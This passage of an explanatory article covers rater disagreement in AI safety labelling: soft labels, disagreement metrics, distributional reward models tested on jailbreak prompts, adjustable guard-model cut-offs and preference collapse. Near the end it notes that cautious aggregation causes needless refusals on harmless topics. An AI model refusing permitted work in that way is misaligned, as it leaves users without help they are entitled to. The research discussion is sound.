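| Log loss against the majority label | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Average log loss against all ten ratings | 0.93 | 0.61 |

Accuracy can't distinguish the two classifiers, because both predictions are below 50%. Log loss is lower for the first classifier if the test set has only the majority label, and lower for the second if it has all ten ratings. A developer who trains on soft labels but tests on hard ones may therefore conclude that the soft labels had no effect or even did harm.

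On disputed images of generated digits, which network scored higher depended on which labels counted as correct. When the original computer-made labels counted as correct, the network trained on them scored 88% and the network trained on soft labels scored 59%. When the same two networks were scored against the human majority, the first scored 56% and the second 65%.

Researchers have developed metrics that use the whole spread of ratings. Learning With Disagreements is a recurring competition in which teams predict how people's ratings will differ. According to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), teams in the third edition predicted the share of raters who chose each label in one task and each rater's response in the other.

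*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a change from cross-entropy, which earlier editions used for the first task, to two distance measures. Manhattan distance, used for labels with no natural order, adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of each label. Wasserstein distance, used for rating scales, measures how much of the prediction has to move, and how far, to match the ratings.

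For the fasting plan, 40% of raters gave a score of 0, 30% gave 1 and 30% gave 4. Suppose one model predicts that the last 30% will give a 3, and another predicts that they will give a 0.

| Measure | Predicts 3 instead of 4 | Predicts 0 instead of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | infinite | infinite |
| Manhattan distance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.3 | 1.2 |

Only the Wasserstein distance reflects that the first model nearly caught a warning of severe harm and the second missed it. Cross-entropy is infinite for both because each model gave zero probability to a score that some raters chose. In safety work, a developer may want a heavy penalty for ruling out a danger that somebody saw, but a few such items can dominate the average.

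For the second task, the competition scored predictions of unordered labels by their error rate. It scored predictions on rating scales by the average distance between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the length of the scale. Predicting a 3 for someone who gave a 4 then counts as an error of 0.25 rather than a complete miss. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes that the two measures are identical for yes-or-no labels.

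None of these metrics can compensate for a small panel. If 30% of all raters would flag an item, a perfect model predicts 30%. When only three raters label the item in the test data, that model's average KL divergence from their observed share is still 0.21. With a hundred raters, it is about 0.005. Part of the divergence on POPQUORN, which has about seven raters per text, is therefore sampling error that no training method could remove.

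Panel size doesn't fully explain when soft labels help. They raised accuracy on ChaosNLI with a hundred raters and on the digits with only six, but made no difference on the harder CIFAR-10H images with 50. The number of raters matters more in the test data than in the training data, where sampling errors average out over many similar items. To check the prediction for the fasting plan, a developer needs a large panel to rate that particular answer.

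## Keeping the distribution and deciding later

A classifier trained on soft labels estimates the share of raters who would flag an answer, so a developer can choose the blocking threshold after training. Similarly, a reward model can output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the developer can decide later whether to use the average, the worst few per cent or something else.

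### Hidden context

A standard reward model is trained on choices between two answers to a prompt, without data on who chose or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. In their example, a chatbot advises students applying to college. Most come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The training data doesn't include students' incomes, so the reward model learns to score grant information low. This saves well-off students a little time, but low-income students may never hear about money they need.

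For the fasting plan, the hidden context might be a rater's history of eating disorders, the instructions they received, or their mood that day.

Hidden context does little harm if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a standard reward model still ranks answers by average utility in this case. The proof doesn't apply when people disagree far more about some answers than about others, as with the fasting plan and a muffin recipe.

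Their remedy, distributional preference learning, has two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each answer a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that answer a beats answer b is then

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training picks the means and standard deviations that make the raters' choices most likely.

The model can estimate an answer's spread without two scores for that answer. Suppose the cautious reply and the fasting plan both have a mean of 1, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the reply and 2 for the plan. The table gives their win rates against two other answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

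| | Against an answer with mean 0 | Against an answer with mean 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious reply | 92% | 8% |
| Fasting plan | 69% | 31% |

The plan often loses to the weak answer and often beats the strong one, so training gives it a wide spread of scores. These scores have no fixed unit, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged. A developer therefore has to anchor the scores to graded ratings before applying a cut-off such as 2.

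The categorical version uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and learns a probability for each. It can represent raters who split into groups, such as 40% at 0, 30% at 1 and 30% at 4. A bell curve fitted to the same ratings would peak at 1.5, a score that no rater gave.

Both versions treat the scores of two competing answers as independent, although the same rater judges both. Suppose all ten raters prefer the draft of the fasting plan with the clearer warning, but three still consider both drafts severely harmful. The clearer draft wins every time, and the model can fit that result only if both spreads are narrow compared with the gap between the means. Comparisons with very different answers, such as refusals, are needed to reveal the disagreement.

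### One model, two readings

The 2023 experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic that contains pairs of chatbot answers. Raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the two halves together, without labels showing which instruction applied to each pair.

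They tested the reward models on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a chatbot's safety training. Each prompt came with one safe and one harmful answer, and the researchers counted how often each model scored the harmful one higher. They also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Score used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
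|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness | single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness | single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance | both | 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | both | mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical | both | 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

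The categorical model did worse than the standard one when the team used the mean of its predicted scores. When the team instead used the 1st percentile, the score that only 1% of the predicted spread falls below, the same model preferred the harmful answer less than half as often, and its agreement on helpfulness didn't change. The whole improvement came from the choice of statistic. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt is often helpful, so it scores well under one set of instructions and badly under the other, which gives it a middling mean but a very low 1st percentile.

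The spreads also showed that the models were missing information that affected the scores. In the mean-and-variance version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

These results are three years old, and the team tested only which answers the reward models preferred, without using the models to train a chatbot. The hidden context was also unusually simple, because each of two sets of instructions covered half the data. A danger that three raters in a hundred notice would be much harder to detect. Malicious raters who supply 2% of the ratings and always give the worst score would also make the 1st percentile useless for comparing answers, because it would be the same for every answer.

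### Later designs

A quantile reward model outputs several percentiles directly. Training applies the tilted absolute loss once for each percentile, so it requires no assumption about how the ratings are distributed. For the fasting plan's harm scores, the correct outputs would be 0 for the 20th percentile, 1 for the median and 4 for the 80th. The loss requires a numeric target, so this design suits graded ratings better than simple comparisons.

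*Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models score answers similarly whether raters agreed or split. It also often traced disagreement to vague tasks, differences in response style and refusals, not just rater error, according to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026). A wide spread of ratings therefore doesn't always mean that raters disagree about morals. If the prompt is vague, the best response may be a clarifying question.

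Another approach keeps several reward functions instead of one spread per answer. Halpern and colleagues describe pairwise calibrated rewards, a method four of them published in 2025. It fits a small set of weighted reward functions so that the combined weight of those scoring one answer above another matches the share of raters who prefer that answer. The ten raters' rankings need three functions, one for each ranking that occurred, weighted 60%, 10% and 30%. Together they correctly predict that 40% of raters prefer the cautious reply to the plan, whereas the single Bradley-Terry score predicted 54%. Two functions weighted 65% and 35% would come within five percentage points of the raters' actual share on every pair.

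The reward functions needn't correspond to real groups of people. If raters split evenly on every pair among three answers, the population might be two equal camps with opposite rankings, or six equal groups, one for each possible ranking. Either set of reward functions would fit the data perfectly.

### Choosing a reading

A developer who keeps the full distribution of ratings still needs an aggregation rule before training a chatbot, because the standard training objective takes one number per answer, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Suppose the chatbot could also suggest a five-day fast, and the ten raters' harm scores for that answer are 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2.

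| Reading | Ten-day plan | Five-day plan | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.5 | neither |
| 80th percentile | 4 | 2 | five-day plan |
| Share at 2 or above | 30% | 60% | ten-day plan |

The third reading doesn't account for severity, so it favours an answer that three people consider severely harmful over one that nobody does. The 80th percentile reflects those three ratings, but it wouldn't if they made up less than a fifth of the panel.

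The choice also affects what gets blocked. With a cut-off of 2, the ten-day plan passes under the mean but is blocked under the 80th percentile. The share of 30% blocks it if the developer tolerates flags from at most 20% of raters, but not if the limit is 50%. A developer could have applied any of these rules to the ratings before training, but applying them afterwards lets the developer change the rule without collecting new labels.

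Developers who keep a set of reward functions must also choose how to use it. Halpern and colleagues list several options, including showing the user several answers, following the function that best fits the user's stated preference, and picking a function at random. With random picking, the model would give the ten raters' favourite answers in proportion to their support, so it would give the ten-day plan in 60% of conversations, whether or not the user had an eating disorder.

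*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) describes a method that treats each group's preferences as a separate objective. It looks for chatbots that can't be made better for one group without becoming worse for another. Many chatbots can meet this condition, including one that serves only the largest group, so the developer still has to pick one.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes a rule for that choice. It measures each group's loss against the best chatbot for that group alone, and minimises the largest loss. MaxMin-RLHF instead raises the lowest reward. A group that values every answer at between 0.1 and 0.2 would dominate the result under MaxMin-RLHF, but under the new rule it can never lose more than 0.1.

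### Setting the cut-off at deployment

*FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that gives each prompt or answer a risk score from 0 to 100 and lets whoever deploys it choose the cut-off. The paper suggests cut-offs of 20 for strict moderation, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose, but a company can also tune its own on a small set of labelled examples. If the fasting plan scored 35, a children's app with the strict cut-off would block it and services with the other two would let it through, all without retraining the model.

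Moving the cut-off on an ordinary guard model works less well. Ding and colleagues built a test set of 4,000 items with five levels of severity, and tuned the cut-offs of existing open guard models separately for each strictness setting. Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts was still 19.2% lower under the loose setting than under the strict one.

Part of that drop comes from the test itself, because half of the items count as harmful under the strict setting but only a quarter under the loose one. A guard model that caught 90% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 10% of the others in both settings would score 0.90 under the strict setting and 0.82 under the loose one, a drop of 9%. The rest of the drop probably comes from how developers train guard models. A model trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels gets little signal for separating moderate harm from extreme harm.

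FlexGuard's score measures severity, not disagreement. A language model assigned the training scores using a written rubric, so an answer that everyone finds mildly harmful can get the same score as one that a few people find severely harmful.

Earlier aggregation also affects the scores. Ding and colleagues rescaled each training score into a range set by the item's original safe-or-unsafe label. Some items came from Aegis2.0, where that label is a majority vote. If a majority had labelled the fasting plan safe, its training score would have fallen in the safe range, however severe the language model rated it. A company that adjusts FlexGuard's cut-off therefore still relies partly on majority votes from years before.

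### What one comparison per rater can't show

A developer can keep only the disagreement that the ratings record. Suppose 100 raters each compare the fasting plan with a refusal, and 50 choose each. The raters may all be indifferent and effectively choosing at random, or 50 may always choose the plan and 50 always choose the refusal. To distinguish these explanations, the developer has to ask the same raters again, because one choice per rater fits both, even with a million raters.

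| | Plan twice | Refusal twice | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Two firm camps | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Each round on its own still splits 50 to 50. The difference is whether each person's two choices match, so the developer has to record who made which choice.

Saravanan and colleagues count a choice of the plan as +1 and a choice of the refusal as −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance between raters' average choices. This variance is twice the difference between the rate at which two different raters disagree and the rate at which one rater contradicts their own earlier choice. If half the raters always choose the plan and the other half always choose the refusal, the rates are 50% and 0%, so persistent disagreement is 1. If every rater chooses by coin toss, both rates are 50%, so it is 0. If half the raters choose the plan 80% of the time and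 the other half choose it 20% of the time, the rates are 50% and 32%, so it is 0.36.

Some raters may find both answers equally bad and choose one only because the form requires it. Repeats can't distinguish them from raters with weak preferences, so the form also needs a "neither" option. The formula assumes that the two choices are independent once a rater's preferences are fixed. But a rater who remembers their first choice may repeat it to look consistent, which makes a random choice look like a strong preference.

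The second comparison can also involve different answers. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that two comparisons per rater reveal the full distribution of preferences, while one reveals only the average. The proof assumes that utility is a weighted sum of known features, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the developer can choose which answers to compare.

Suppose the features are practical detail and clear warnings. In one population, half the people want detail, half dislike it, and nobody cares about warnings. In another, half want warnings, half dislike them, and nobody cares about detail. Each rater sees two pairs of answers. In both pairs, the first answer has much more detail than the second, but its warning is slightly stronger in one pair and slightly weaker in the other.

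Both populations split 50 to 50 on each pair. But people who care about detail choose the more detailed answer either twice or never, while people who care about warnings choose it exactly once. The developer can then tell whether adding detail would divide users or leave them indifferent.

The assumption that everyone's weights have the same overall size is a strong one for safety, because it rules out a small group with far more at stake than everyone else. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) drops such restrictions and proves that anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine even which answer has the highest average utility. Two choices by the same person can be used to estimate how much utilities vary, and the team uses this estimate to bring training closer to the average.

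A developer with enough information about raters can recover the average utility advantage exactly. Suppose two groups judge the same pair, and the plan's utility advantage over the refusal is d₁ for one group and d₂ for the other. If their choices follow the logistic curve, the odds that both choose the plan rather than both choosing the refusal are e^(d₁ + d₂). The average advantage is half the logarithm of those odds.

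This calculation uses only unanimous choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, a broad class of methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons must discard every split vote to find the best average. They suggest training a separate reward model for each group and then averaging the models' scores, which uses all the data.

A single question can also be enough if it asks for more than a choice between two answers. Chidambaram and colleagues build on a result from econometrics that, under mild conditions, one choice among three answers per rater reveals the distribution. Suppose half of the raters value the refusal, the cautious reply and the plan at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half value them at −2, 0 and 2. Raters then split 50 to 50 on every pair, as they would if they were all indifferent. But when they choose among all three, 44% choose the refusal,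 44% the plan and only 12% the cautious reply, whereas indifferent raters would choose each a third of the time.

Asking raters whether their preference is strong works for a similar reason, since only the two firm camps would say yes. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* extends its proof to one such graded comparison per rater. This requires all raters to mean the same thing by "strong", which is usually hard to ensure with graded scales.

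### Costs and replies

Because the extra questions cost money, Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating comparisons only on a small subset of the data. Even so, measuring persistent disagreement on a single question takes many ratings. With the thresholds from their simulations, their formula requires about 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 single choices to guarantee a correct classification with 95% probability. That is very cautious, since the simulations worked reliably with 512 single choices and at most 64 repeats per question. But few safety datasets have anywhere near even that many ratings per item, so it is more realistic for a developer to measure persistence for a whole category, such as medical advice, than for each answer.

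Distributional preference learning aims to represent only the variation that would remain with unlimited data. In practice, a reward model may also produce a wide spread because it has seen few examples of a topic, such as fasting advice. A fitted spread does not separate careless ratings from sincere ones either. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) cautions against treating a fitted scale as a measure of rating noise.

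A narrow spread can mislead as well. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, tested four language models on four collections of online posts and comments. The models were less certain about posts that human raters disagreed about. But when the models chose a label that no human rater had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones.

More data can help distinguish the model's ignorance from disagreement among raters. If the spread narrows when a developer trains the model on all of the ratings instead of half, it was probably due in part to ignorance. Any spread caused by lasting disagreement should remain. The developer can also ask a new panel to rate items with a wide spread. Until the two causes are distinguished, a cautious reading such as the 1st percentile penalises both. That may be sensible for questions about weapons, but it leads to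 needless refusals on harmless topics that the model rarely saw in training.

Late decisions can also be harder for the public to scrutinise. Outsiders can inspect the labels in a published dataset, but a company can change a cut-off at any time without telling anyone. Early decisions are often just as obscure, though, since few users know that a majority of three raters shaped what their chatbot refuses. A company that keeps the full spread of ratings can publish its cut-off, record every change and report how many answers each change affects. Shirali and colleagues regard the choice of aggregation as a social and policy question as well as a technical one. That is a good reason to require such records, since a company that decides late could otherwise choose not to keep them.

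Finally, training a chatbot may erase the disagreement even if the labels preserve it. Halpern and colleagues describe preference collapse, in which training makes a chatbot concentrate on a few high-reward answers even when the reward supports a wider range. This happened in the earlier example, where raters preferred the fasting plan to a refusal 7 to 3, but the chatbot became almost certain to give the plan once β, the weight on high scores, reached 10. The result also depends on how often the chatbot gave each answer before training. At β = 1, a chatbot that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving the plan 70% of the time, matching the raters, but one that already gave the plan 90% of the time would end up giving it 95% of the time.

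A developer can limit collapse by using a smaller β, or by training several chatbots on different reward functions and choosing among them at random. Collapse doesn't affect a guard model's spread, because the guard model blocks answers without changing how the chatbot writes them. For dangerous requests, collapse may even be desirable, since a 30% chance of a refusal is little protection for someone with an eating disorder. But collapse makes the choice of how to read the distribution more important. A chatbot trained hard on the 80th percentile would nearly always give the fasting answer that suggests five days, while one trained hard on the share of flags would nearly always give the one that suggests ten.
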